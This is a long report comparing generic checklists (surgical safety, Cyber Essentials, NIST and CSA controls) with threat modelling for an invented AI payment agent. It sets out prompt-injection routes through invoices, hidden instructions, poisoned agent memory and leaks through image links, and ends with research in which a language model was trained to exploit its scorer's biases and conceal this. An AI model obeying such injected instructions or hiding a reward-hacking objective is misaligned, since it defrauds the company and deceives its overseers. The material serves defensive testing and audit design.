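| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, while chance could explain the small falls in Ontario. None of the 101 Ontario hospitals had a statistically significant fall in deaths on its own, but an average hospital had only about eight deaths in three months, so even a large fall might not have been significant.

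The eight-hospital study had no control group, so something other than the checklist may have improved care. The hospitals' managers supported the project, the researchers visited each site, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not affect the result, and that no single hospital accounted for it.

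The figures for individual hospitals are mixed evidence about how the checklist worked. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier trials had shown that such antibiotics prevent infections, so the checklist probably helped by getting staff to take a useful step they had often left out. But at one hospital in a richer country, staff were already completing all six tracked steps for 94% of patients. That share stayed the same, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, or something else may have changed.

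### Why Ontario's result was different

The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, blames the way Ontario introduced it. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, he points out that the province required hospitals to use a checklist without training their teams, and that the researchers looked at only the first three months. He also thinks the study was too small to show whether the 9% fall in deaths was real, partly because a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which almost nobody dies from.

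The study was large enough to rule out a much bigger effect, though. If the checklist had halved deaths in Ontario, about 380 patients would have died in the second period instead of the roughly 690 who did. By a rough calculation, the figures are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall in deaths of nearly a fifth.

Another possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in early 2013. Gawande doubts such figures because British hospitals also reported near-universal adoption, but observers there found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, who wrote that "it is not the act of ticking off a checklist that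 reduces complications", but the actions it calls for.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. Urbach and his colleagues note that several items, such as monitoring a patient's oxygen, had been standard practice in North America for decades. The patient safety site PSNet suggests in its summary of *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* that a checklist may not help once complications are rare enough. The eight-hospital study gives this some support. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% at those in richer ones, a drop that could be due to chance.

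These explanations have different implications for checklist writers. If staff only ticked the boxes, the remedy is training and observation, but if they were already doing what the list required, better enforcement would achieve very little.

### Later evidence from surgery

*A meta-analysis of the efficacy of preoperative surgical safety checklists* (Biccard, Rodseth and colleagues, 2016) combined three randomised trials with 6,060 patients. Patients in the checklist groups were 41% less likely to die and 36% less likely to have complications. However, 5,295 of the patients came from one Norwegian trial, in which ordinary care always came before the checklist, so other improvements over time could have affected the result. Leaving out an Indian trial that may have measured outcomes unreliably made the effect on deaths borderline but hardly changed the effect on complications.

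In the 2019 debate *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and a co-author objected that the Norwegian trial covered just two hospitals and excluded patients whose teams had not used the checklist as instructed. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme but not across the whole state. Hospitals that finish such a programme may be better at improving their care anyway. Gawande and his co-author accepted much of this, but argued that motivated teams still need a good tool.

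Scotland is a better test because its programme was national. Deaths after surgery fell by 39%, with no similar change among patients who did not have operations, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. The programme included more than the checklist, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the checklist.

More recent reviews still favour the checklist, but the underlying studies remain weak. *Transforming surgical care and safety* cites pooled results up to 2021 that show 23% fewer deaths. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses that all found benefits, but rated confidence in their results "critically low". The checklist probably prevents complications where hospitals train staff to use it, but probably doesn't halve deaths in hospitals that are already fairly safe. Even its critics in the 2019 debate want hospitals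 to keep using it, mainly because it improves teamwork.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government certification scheme with five basic security controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malicious software, and prompt installation of security updates. Some government contracts require the certification.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examines what these five controls prevent. The team compared a random sample of 200 publicly recorded software vulnerabilities with the systems of four small and medium-sized firms, including a hotel business and a web developer. Of the 200, 137 affected at least one firm. Two researchers then independently judged whether the controls would protect the firms.

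| Effect of the controls | Vulnerabilities | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 95 | 69% |
| Partial protection | 40 | 29% |
| No protection | 2 | 1% |

The firms had very different businesses, but the controls fully mitigated between 62% and 72% of the vulnerabilities at each one. This is good evidence that one short list can suit many organisations. In its 2024 evaluation of the scheme, the UK government summarised the result as 99% of vulnerabilities mitigated, a figure that includes those only partly mitigated. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would stay exposed until a supplier released a security update.

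Such and colleagues, whose work the UK government sponsored, assumed that firms would apply the controls almost perfectly. They considered only remote attacks with widely available tools, and left out phishing, dishonest employees and attackers who pick a particular target. The government makes a much broader claim on its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, that the scheme "helps protect against almost all cyber threats".

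In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's reports and marked the points at which a control could have stopped the attacker. The five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most attacks early on. Once an attacker was further inside, firms often needed other measures as well, such as backups, staff training and monitoring. These results may overstate how well the controls work, because seeing where a control would have helped is easier after a breach than before one.

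### What the insurance figures can show

In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a British minister said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) mentions an earlier figure of 80%.

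Certified firms may have differed from the others before they applied, because a firm that volunteers for a security certificate probably takes security more seriously than most. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in early 2024.

The insurance could also distort the comparison. According to Knowall's *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026), certified businesses with a turnover under £20 million automatically get £25,000 of cover. Some of them may face little risk and would never have bought a policy, and some may forget they have one. Uncertified firms with cyber insurance had to buy it, perhaps because they had more to lose.

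An invented example shows how much such differences could matter. Suppose careful firms have a 0.1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms a 1% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful, but only 10% of the others are, then 0.19% of certified firms and 0.91% of the others will make a claim each year. Certified firms would make 79% fewer claims even though certification did nothing. If certification also halved the risk of every certified firm, they would make about 90% fewer claims, which is close to the government's figure.

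Cyber Essentials may therefore work well and still prevent far fewer than 92% of claims. A better test would follow firms that got certified because a large customer required it, and compare them with similar firms whose customers did not.

### Conditions for one list to suit many systems

A fixed list is useful when the systems it covers have the same hazards. Almost any surgery can lead to bleeding or infection, and almost any firm has accounts and software to protect. Suppose a company has the payment agent and a search tool that finds and summarises documents for staff. Both need secure logins, handle personal data, and may depend on a model that a supplier can change. But the search tool's worst failure might be to show the salary file to the wrong employee, while the payment agent can send money to a thief.

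Checklists work best against omissions. A reminder can keep an engineer from forgetting to carry over the access restrictions when connecting a search tool to the company's files, or to set a spending limit for a payment agent. But a fraudster who keeps trying new wording until the agent obeys can succeed even if nobody has forgotten anything.

A reminder also does little good unless people know what to do. Surgeons knew that antibiotics prevent infections, and engineers know that the search tool should check a user's permissions before it retrieves a document. A spending limit reliably caps the loss from any one payment. Nobody has an equally dependable way to make a language model ignore hidden instructions, so an item such as "Protect the agent against prompt injection" states a goal but no action the company can complete.

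Someone other than the person filling in the form should be able to check whether the work was done. Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures are a warning against relying on ticked boxes alone. An auditor can log in to the search tool as a junior employee and ask for the salary file, or try to make the payment agent exceed its limit. Passing one such test does not prove that the agent resists manipulation.

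Finally, for a generic checklist to work, the right action should change slowly. A rule about access to salary files may stay valid for years, although the company must recheck it when adding documents. But attackers can change their methods against the payment agent within days, and a new model may respond differently to the old methods.

The search tool meets these conditions fairly well. The payment agent meets them for logins and spending limits, but not for manipulation through email. The five-item template from the start of this report suits the two systems to different degrees:

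| Item | Search tool | Payment agent | Does it belong on a list for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias test | Little to measure in most searches | May reveal late payments to small suppliers | No, only for systems that affect how people or firms are treated |
| Model card | Can warn staff about poor answers | Can show which model the company tested | Yes, if it gives the version and date |
| Explanation method | Links to the source documents | A record of each action | Only if the item specifies the evidence for each kind of system |
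| Privacy notice | Covers personal data in company files | Covers suppliers' names and bank details | Yes |
| Named overseer | Can correct access rights | Can stop payments | Yes, if the person has the authority to switch the system off |

A better checklist for both systems would add the access limits and security updates from Cyber Essentials, a log of what each system does, and a new test whenever the model changes. These items address hazards both systems share, and an auditor can check each one without relying on the company's word.

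Writers can also make a list fit more systems by adding conditional items. The surgical checklist requires extra preparation only if the patient may lose at least half a litre of blood. An AI template could include "If the system can pay anyone, a person must confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file". The company would skip this item for the search tool, but for the payment agent, the call would stop many thefts by someone who had taken over a supplier's mailbox.

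## Deriving tests from a system's own risks

The phone call about new bank details belongs on that template only because its writer already knew that thieves take over suppliers' mailboxes. A company can find such hazards for itself by starting from its own system and working towards a set of tests, in eight steps:

1. Draw the system, including its inputs, tools, permissions, people and suppliers.
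2. List what could go wrong.
3. Compare the list with public catalogues of attacks.
4. Rank the hazards by likelihood and loss.
5. For each hazard, write a claim and the observation that would refute it.
6. Match the hazards with the checks the company already has.
7. Decide how many trials each test needs.
8. Name the changes that will reopen the evaluation.

Most of the methods behind these steps predate AI agents, so engineers have less experience using them on agents than on ordinary software.

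### Drawing the system

Suppose the company built the payment agent on a rented language model. The drawing has a box for each part of the system and an arrow wherever data or commands pass between parts. The table lists the parts in one plausible version.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Receives invoices and messages | Anyone who knows the address |
| Supplier file | Holds bank details | Accounts staff and the agent |
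| Order records | Show what the company ordered and received | Purchasing staff |
| Agent's notes | Keep facts from one task to the next | The agent |
| Model and system prompt | Determine what the agent does next | The model's developer and the company's engineers |
| Mail tool | Sends the agent's messages | The company's engineers |
| Banking software | Sends payments | Finance staff, who set the limits |
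| Overseer | Can cancel payments | Her manager |

The last column shows that a stranger can write to the mailbox, and that the agent can respond by changing a supplier's bank details and then paying the new account. The company may decide immediately that the agent shouldn't have both permissions. The notes are also a concern because something the agent reads in one email could affect a payment weeks later.

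Engineers should copy the permissions from the live settings, not the design documents. The company's threat model assumed that the agent could send mail only to colleagues, but somebody may have lifted that restriction during a trial and forgotten to restore it. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went wrong because of a similar assumption about an internet connection.

### What STRIDE and STPA find

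Microsoft engineers developed STRIDE in 1999 to find security flaws in software designs. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of attack, and an analyst considers each one at every arrow in the drawing. The table shows this for the arrow from the mailbox to the agent.

| Kind of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A thief writes from a real supplier's mailbox |
| Tampering (altering data) | Someone changes the account number on a genuine invoice before it arrives |
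| Repudiation (denying an action) | A supplier denies having sent new bank details, and the company hasn't kept the email |
| Information disclosure | An email persuades the agent to forward a price list |
| Denial of service | Thousands of fake invoices delay the real ones |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have) | Hidden text lets a stranger use the agent's permission to pay |

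System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it with colleagues to deal with accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then the control actions, which are commands that one part of the system gives another. For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows these four ways for the agent's command to release a payment.

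| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | A small supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | A supplier resends an invoice and the agent pays twice |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before anyone has called to confirm new bank details |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | A batch of 100 payments breaks off after 40, and the agent starts again from the top |

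STPA treats people as part of the system too. Suppose the overseer can cancel a payment within an hour, but receives a summary of the day's payments at five o'clock. She would learn of most payments too late to cancel them. The summary might also list each supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, so a payment to a thief would look normal. The overseer could do her job perfectly and still be unable to prevent the loss.

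Both methods would reveal the theft through a supplier's mailbox. An analyst would find it with STRIDE by considering a false sender, or with STPA by considering a payment that the agent shouldn't have made. STRIDE is likely to miss the double payment, the interrupted batch and the late summary, because none of them needs an attacker. STPA would reveal the leaked price list only if the analyst had included confidential information among the losses and sending email among the commands. A company with little time could use STRIDE for the arrows that carry text from outsiders and STPA for the commands that move money.

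One invented system can't show which method finds more hazards in general. The results also depend on who does the analysis, as Stevens and colleagues acknowledged about their own reading of security standards, so two people should each do the analysis separately before they compare lists.

### Checking the list against public catalogues

Catalogues of known attacks can fill some of the gaps. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), one of the largest for AI, groups techniques by 16 tactics, or attackers' aims, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. The table compares the July 2026 release with the company's list.

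| ATLAS technique | What it could mean for the payment agent | Effect on the company's list |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A thief poses as a supplier | Already there |
| Disguised prompts | Instructions in white text, an image, a file's metadata or a simple code | More variants to test |
| Poisoned memory | An email makes the agent note that a new account is "confirmed", and it pays that account weeks later | New hazard |
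| Changed configuration | An intruder switches off human approval | New hazard |
| Leaks through displayed responses | The agent's summary contains a link to an image, with a price list hidden in the link | New route for a known hazard |

With the last technique, the price list may leak even if the agent can email only colleagues. When a colleague opens the summary, her mail program may automatically request the image from the attacker's server, and that request contains the price list.

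MITRE also labels the maturity of each technique. Impersonation is "Realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, while memory poisoning is "Demonstrated", meaning it has worked on a realistic system. These labels help estimate likelihood, but they don't show how often an attack happens or whether it would work on a particular agent.

The OWASP list for agents is much shorter. Its ten entries include memory poisoning, supply chain weaknesses, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in an agent, according to FINOS. From the entry on trust, the company might ask whether the overseer believes the agent's explanations too readily. The entry on communication doesn't apply because the company has only one agent. The analyst should record that reason so that a colleague who later adds another agent knows to reconsider the entry.

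Catalogues go out of date at different speeds, so a company should record which edition of each one it used. OWASP released its list in December 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases and that one project with industry contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks focused on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December.

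It is better to consult the catalogues after the analysis than before. People who start from a list of attacks may stop at the end of it. These three catalogues are mostly about attackers, so an analyst who relied on them could easily overlook risks that involve no attacker, such as a supplier innocently sending an invoice twice.

### Ranking hazards when the numbers are guesses

The company can't test everything equally thoroughly, so it ranks the hazards by likelihood and loss. Injected instructions rank first in the earlier estimate, at $50,000 a year. For most other hazards, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

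Suppose the chance that a thief uses a supplier's mailbox this year is between 2% and 20%, and the loss would be $100,000. The expected loss is $2,000 to $20,000. Suppose the agent also makes five to ten double payments a year that the company fails to recover, at $1,000 each. That expected loss is $5,000 to $10,000. The ranges overlap, so the company doesn't know which hazard is worse. It could narrow the first range by asking its bank how many business customers report such thefts. It could narrow the second by asking the clerk who used to pay the invoices, who may know how often suppliers send duplicates.

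Hazards that could bankrupt the company or harm outsiders should rank high whatever their expected loss. The ranking should determine how much effort each hazard gets, but every hazard should stay on the list. A guess that ranked a hazard near the bottom may be wrong, and nobody can correct it if the hazard is no longer listed.

### Claims that a test can refute

For each hazard, the company next writes a claim about the system and an observation that would disprove it. "The agent is secure against email fraud" is a poor claim because people can argue about whether an incident refutes it. The claims in the table are narrower.

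| Hazard | Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an invoice | No email can make the agent pay without a matching order | A payment with no matching order after a test email |
| A thief in a supplier's mailbox | No money goes to a new account until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file | A payment with an earlier time than the call |
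| A resent invoice | The agent pays for each delivery once | Two payments for one delivery |
| Poisoned notes | An email about one invoice doesn't change how the agent handles a later one | The agent treats identical invoices differently after a planted email |
| Late cancellation | The overseer can stop any payment above $10,000 before it leaves | A drill in which her cancellation arrives too late |

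Writing down the observation often exposes a weak claim. To compare the times of a payment and a phone call, for example, the company has to log both. If nobody logs the calls, the company can't support its claim about new accounts, however careful its staff are. The completed table can also be used to build an assurance case, a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence.

The wording of a claim affects what a passed test means. The first claim in the table covers payments without a matching order, but a fraudster might persuade the agent to pay too much for a real order. The company can either widen the claim or add that fraud as a separate hazard.

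### A table of hazards and checks

The company can now compare its hazards with the five checks it has completed. A dash in the next table means the check would give the same result whether or not the system had the problem.

| Hazard | Bias test | Model card | Explanation method | Privacy notice | Named overseer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions trigger a payment | – | – | – | – | – | Untested |
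| Thief in a supplier's mailbox redirects a payment | – | – | – | – | – | Untested |
| Agent pays an invoice twice | – | – | – | – | – | Untested |
| Planted note affects later payments | – | – | – | – | – | Untested |
| Price list leaks through an image link | – | – | – | – | – | Untested |
| Cancellation comes too late | – | – | – | – | Shows that someone has the job | Partly tested |
| Model changes without notice | – | Shows which version the company tested | – | – | – | Partly tested |
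| Small suppliers get paid late | Compares delays | – | – | – | – | Tested |

If a hazard's row contains only dashes, none of the checks test for it, and the company needs either a new test or a reason to accept the risk. The explanation method and the privacy notice have only dashes in their columns because they don't address any hazard in the table.

An empty column may mean that the check is useless for this system or that the analyst missed a hazard. Before dropping a check, she should try to work out what harm it was meant to prevent. The privacy notice tells suppliers' staff how the company uses their bank details. Without it, they might lose the chance to object, and that harm belongs on the list. The law may also require the notice, which would be reason enough to keep it. The explanation method is harder to defend in its present form, and the company could replace it with a log of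 the agent's actions.

The cells should describe what each check observes. If the analyst had written "yes" under the named overseer, a reader might assume someone had tested whether she can stop a payment in time.

The untested rows need different kinds of test. For hidden instructions, a tester can send varied invoices to a copy of the system that uses a fake bank. For the mailbox theft, the test email should look ordinary apart from the new account number. For double payments, the tester can resend an invoice as a reminder, with a new date or file name.

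The planted note is easy to miss because many testers reset an agent after every trial. To find it, a tester has to send the planted email, let the agent finish, and then send a harmless invoice without clearing the agent's notes. Reading the agent's reply may not be enough to detect a leak through the image link, so the tester can place a fake price list among the agent's files and watch whether any part of it reaches a server outside the company.

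Removing a hazard sometimes takes less work than testing for it. If only accounts staff can edit suppliers' bank details, no email can make the agent change them and redirect payments. The company would still need to check that the restriction works and that staff don't simply approve whatever change the agent recommends.

### How many clean trials are enough

A test of an agent's behaviour gives less certainty than a test of a fixed restriction, because the agent may succeed on one invoice and fail on the next. If the agent fails on a share *p* of invoices, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is:

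P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, the tester finds the failure rate at which the system would have a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
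|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

So 300 clean trials support the claim that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of invoices like those in the test. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 trials at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

Whether a 1% rate is good enough depends on the hazard. If the agent handles 600 invoices a day, a 1% rate could mean six double payments a day. An average of fewer than one a day requires a rate below 1 in 600, and supporting that claim takes about 1,800 trials without a double payment.

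The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester makes 300 invoices by putting 30 suppliers' names into each of ten layouts. If the agent's failures depend only on the layout, she has run only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. If all the invoices are neat and in English, she will also learn little about how the agent handles blurred scans in Polish.

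Testers can also invalidate the calculation by reusing the same invoices after a failure. With one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the company fixes the fault, it needs new invoices before it can claim a clean set of 300, because its engineers now know what is in the original test and may have fixed only that case.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The rule of three works reasonably well for double payments, since suppliers who resend invoices aren't trying to find the agent's weaknesses. It works less well for fraud, because a fraudster chooses the email that is most likely to succeed.

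Suppose that one in 10,000 possible wordings of a hidden instruction would make the agent pay. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. If she sees none, her upper bound of 1% on the failure rate is correct for randomly chosen wordings. But a fraudster who automatically tries 10,000 wordings has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. He can then reuse it, so the failure rate for the emails he sends might be close to 100%.

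The fraudster could practise on his own copy of a similar agent, so he may not need to send the company thousands of emails. MITRE lists using such stand-in models as an attack technique, and notes that an attacker may keep revising a prompt until it works consistently.

Testers should therefore imitate this behaviour by studying the agent's responses and changing their approach after each attempt. They should report their effort as well as the number of attempts. For example, they might report that two experienced testers who had read the system prompt spent five days trying to cause a false payment and failed. This result makes it less likely that an easy attack exists, but it isn't a failure rate, and a more skilful attacker might succeed in an afternoon.

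The company can get stronger evidence by assuming that the attack succeeds. A tester takes the agent's place and sends commands directly to the banking software, trying to pay an unapproved account or exceed the limit. If the software refuses, it doesn't matter how persuasive the email was. The software's limits are also easier to test than the agent's judgment, because ordinary software usually responds the same way to the same command. The company can learn more about its maximum loss from a few well-chosen commands than from hundreds of hostile invoices. It still needs to test with the invoices, though, because a fraudster might persuade the agent to make a bad payment that the limits allow.

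### Changes that reopen the evaluation

The company should decide in advance which changes to the system will require it to repeat part of the work, because people eager to launch an update will find it easy to call the change minor.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or system prompt | All tests of the agent's behaviour |
| New tool, such as web search | The drawing and the search for hazards |
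| Higher payment limit or wider permission | The ranking and the tests of that limit |
| Many more invoices | The overseer's drill and the sample sizes |
| New edition of a catalogue | The comparison with that catalogue |
| Loss or near miss | The hazard list, if it didn't include what happened |

Some of these changes happen outside the company, such as when a developer updates its model or MITRE publishes a new technique. Running a small set of test invoices every day would help the company notice an unannounced change to the model, though it couldn't replace a full evaluation.

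Automating tests makes them easier to repeat. Cunningham and Dotter describe code for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Users can choose which model to attack, so a company could run the same scenario before and after an update. MITRE planned to release the code publicly. Testers would still need to invent new attacks as well as run the stored ones, for the reasons above.

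### NIST's tailoring documents

Official bodies have their own ways of fitting controls to systems. Some of NIST's projects have new names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The established method is in NIST's SP 800-53 series, a catalogue of security and privacy controls with accompanying guidance. A federal agency starts from a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a security failure could do. It then tailors the baseline and records its reasons. It removes controls that don't apply, replaces some with equivalents, sets details such as how often to review accounts, and adds controls for threats that the baseline doesn't cover.

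An agency with a payment agent could use tailoring to add the phone call about new bank details. But tailoring, like the two methods in PCI DSS version 4, starts from existing controls, so the agency would add the call only if somebody had already identified the threat.

An overlay does part of the tailoring in advance for one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses:

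- generative assistants
- predictive models
- single agents
- teams of agents
- the development of AI systems

By 20 October 2026 the project had released a concept paper and one annotated outline, a January discussion draft for predictive models (NIST, 2026). A bank with a credit-scoring model can work from that draft, but the company with the payment agent has only the concept paper. The finished overlays will also focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they may not cover an agent that pays the same genuine invoice twice.

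NIST's other project sets priorities instead of specifying controls. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose which outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework matter most for three aims: protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Most of the payment agent's hazards fall under the first aim.

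The draft is broad. Megas and colleagues deliberately don't define AI, and their examples range from taking restaurant orders to balancing a power grid. They cover only cybersecurity, and they leave each organisation to decide how to assess the effects of its own AI. The payment company could therefore learn from the draft to take hostile inputs seriously, but it would still have to work out what a hostile invoice looks like.

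NIST took comments on its *Cyber AI Profile* until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. In November, the project's page still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". According to NIST's report on a January workshop, one theme was how stable the profile would remain over time. Organisations would prefer not to rewrite their programmes every year, but guidance on agents that stays the same for years may miss new attacks.

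### Separate audit guidelines for each role

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, adapts its controls to a company's place in the supply chain. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) introduces the latest version of the Alliance's list of AI controls, which first appeared in 2025. The package includes a 320-question questionnaire. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) lists the five roles the package covers: model providers, cloud service providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers and AI customers.

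This division should prevent a common mismatch, in which companies are tested on controls they can't apply. The new version has 13 controls for model security, including protection of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that rents its model never holds the weights, so it can't protect them. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are for organisations that develop, train and distribute models.

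The guidelines for other roles lead auditors to different evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to confirm that audit procedures are part of software development, for example through security scans before launch and logs of model versions. An auditor who did this might find that the company had changed the payment agent's model since the last test.

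For a company that uses someone else's AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* comes closer to a threat model. Auditors check that the audit schedule reflects the risk of each use and distinguishes experimental systems from mission-critical ones, and that the company has assessed the providers it depends on. The underlying control also requires new assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge. The company still has to decide which changes count as significant, and a list like the one above can help.

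A company's role is a much better guide to its responsibilities than to its hazards. An application provider could own both the payment agent and the internal search tool, but only the payment agent can send money to a thief. An auditor might also confirm that the company plans its audits according to risk without noticing that the plan omits hostile invoices.

Dividing the work by role can create new gaps. The model's developer may expect the company to control what the agent can pay, while the company expects the developer to make the model resist hidden instructions. Both could pass their own audits despite this gap. To find it, the company could go through its table of hazards with the developer and agree on who tests each row, including the case where the model obeys a hidden instruction and the payment limit allows the transfer.

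## Checking that an evaluation would catch the failure

Even if the company and the model's developer agree on who tests each hazard, neither knows whether the tests work. One way to find out is to plant a known flaw, called a seeded fault, and see whether the evaluation finds it. For example, the company could copy the payment agent, instruct the copy to obey anything it reads in an invoice, and put it through the five-item template. The copy would pass, which would show even someone who has never read a threat model that the template misses this hazard.

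A more informative exercise uses several flawed copies and several sound ones, without the testers knowing which are which. The sound copies are necessary because a tester who failed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose the company makes 20 of each, and 19 of the sound copies and 4 of the flawed ones pass its new invoice tests. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, the same as in the earlier example. With only 20 flawed copies, the true share that would pass could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The ratio could therefore be as low as 2 or as high as 17, which is a wide range but one based on measurement rather than a guess.

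Testers can also use seeded faults to estimate how many real flaws remain. If they find 8 of 10 planted flaws, along with 12 real ones that nobody knew about, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones too. That suggests a total of 12 / 0.8 = 15 real flaws, with three still undiscovered. The estimate holds only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

### A shop website with 35 planted flaws

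Most online merchants that handle card data have to pass a security scan by an outside firm every quarter. To test the scanners, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a working online shop with 35 flaws related to PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020). A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the other six concerned how the shop stored card details and passwords. A merchant has to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before it can get a certificate.

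The researchers had six commercial services scan the shop with all its flaws. They then fixed only what each service demanded and ordered another scan. All six certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Scanner | Price | Flaws detected at first (of 29) | Flaws left at certification (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
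| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanner 4 costs a sixth as much as Scanner 1 but got identical results because it runs on Scanner 1's system. Even Scanner 2 left seven flaws that a merchant is supposed to fix. Two of them would let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through a login form.

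Because the researchers knew every flaw, they could see why each one survived. No scanner reported that the shop let customers log in without encryption, which a better scanner would have caught. All six detected that outsiders could reach the database over the internet, but four certified the shop anyway, against the industry's guidelines. A stricter scanner would have refused. No external scan could have found the six storage flaws. Merchants report on storage in a questionnaire instead, and a scanner can verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version.

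The scanners did look for the flaws in the login forms, each sending the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Four general-purpose website scanners also missed most flaws of this kind. Some of the failures therefore reflect the limits of automated scanning, though this doesn't excuse certifying a shop after detecting a serious flaw.

The industry's council already runs each scanner against a test site with seeded faults before approving it, and it keeps changing the tests so that vendors can't learn them. Four of the six scanners had this approval. Passing a seeded test is therefore weak evidence about flaws that the test didn't include.

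Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live websites that take card payments, using a less intrusive tool that looked for 17 of the flaws. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but couldn't confirm it. The sites with flaws weren't necessarily all easy to break into. The most common of these flaws, on 63% of sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, while only 5% left a database port open to the internet.

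### Planting hidden objectives in language models

AI researchers plant flaws by training a model to misbehave. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. One team's failure can't show how much the access mattered, since that team may have been weaker in other ways. But a company that rents its model and has no training data to search might miss a similar flaw.

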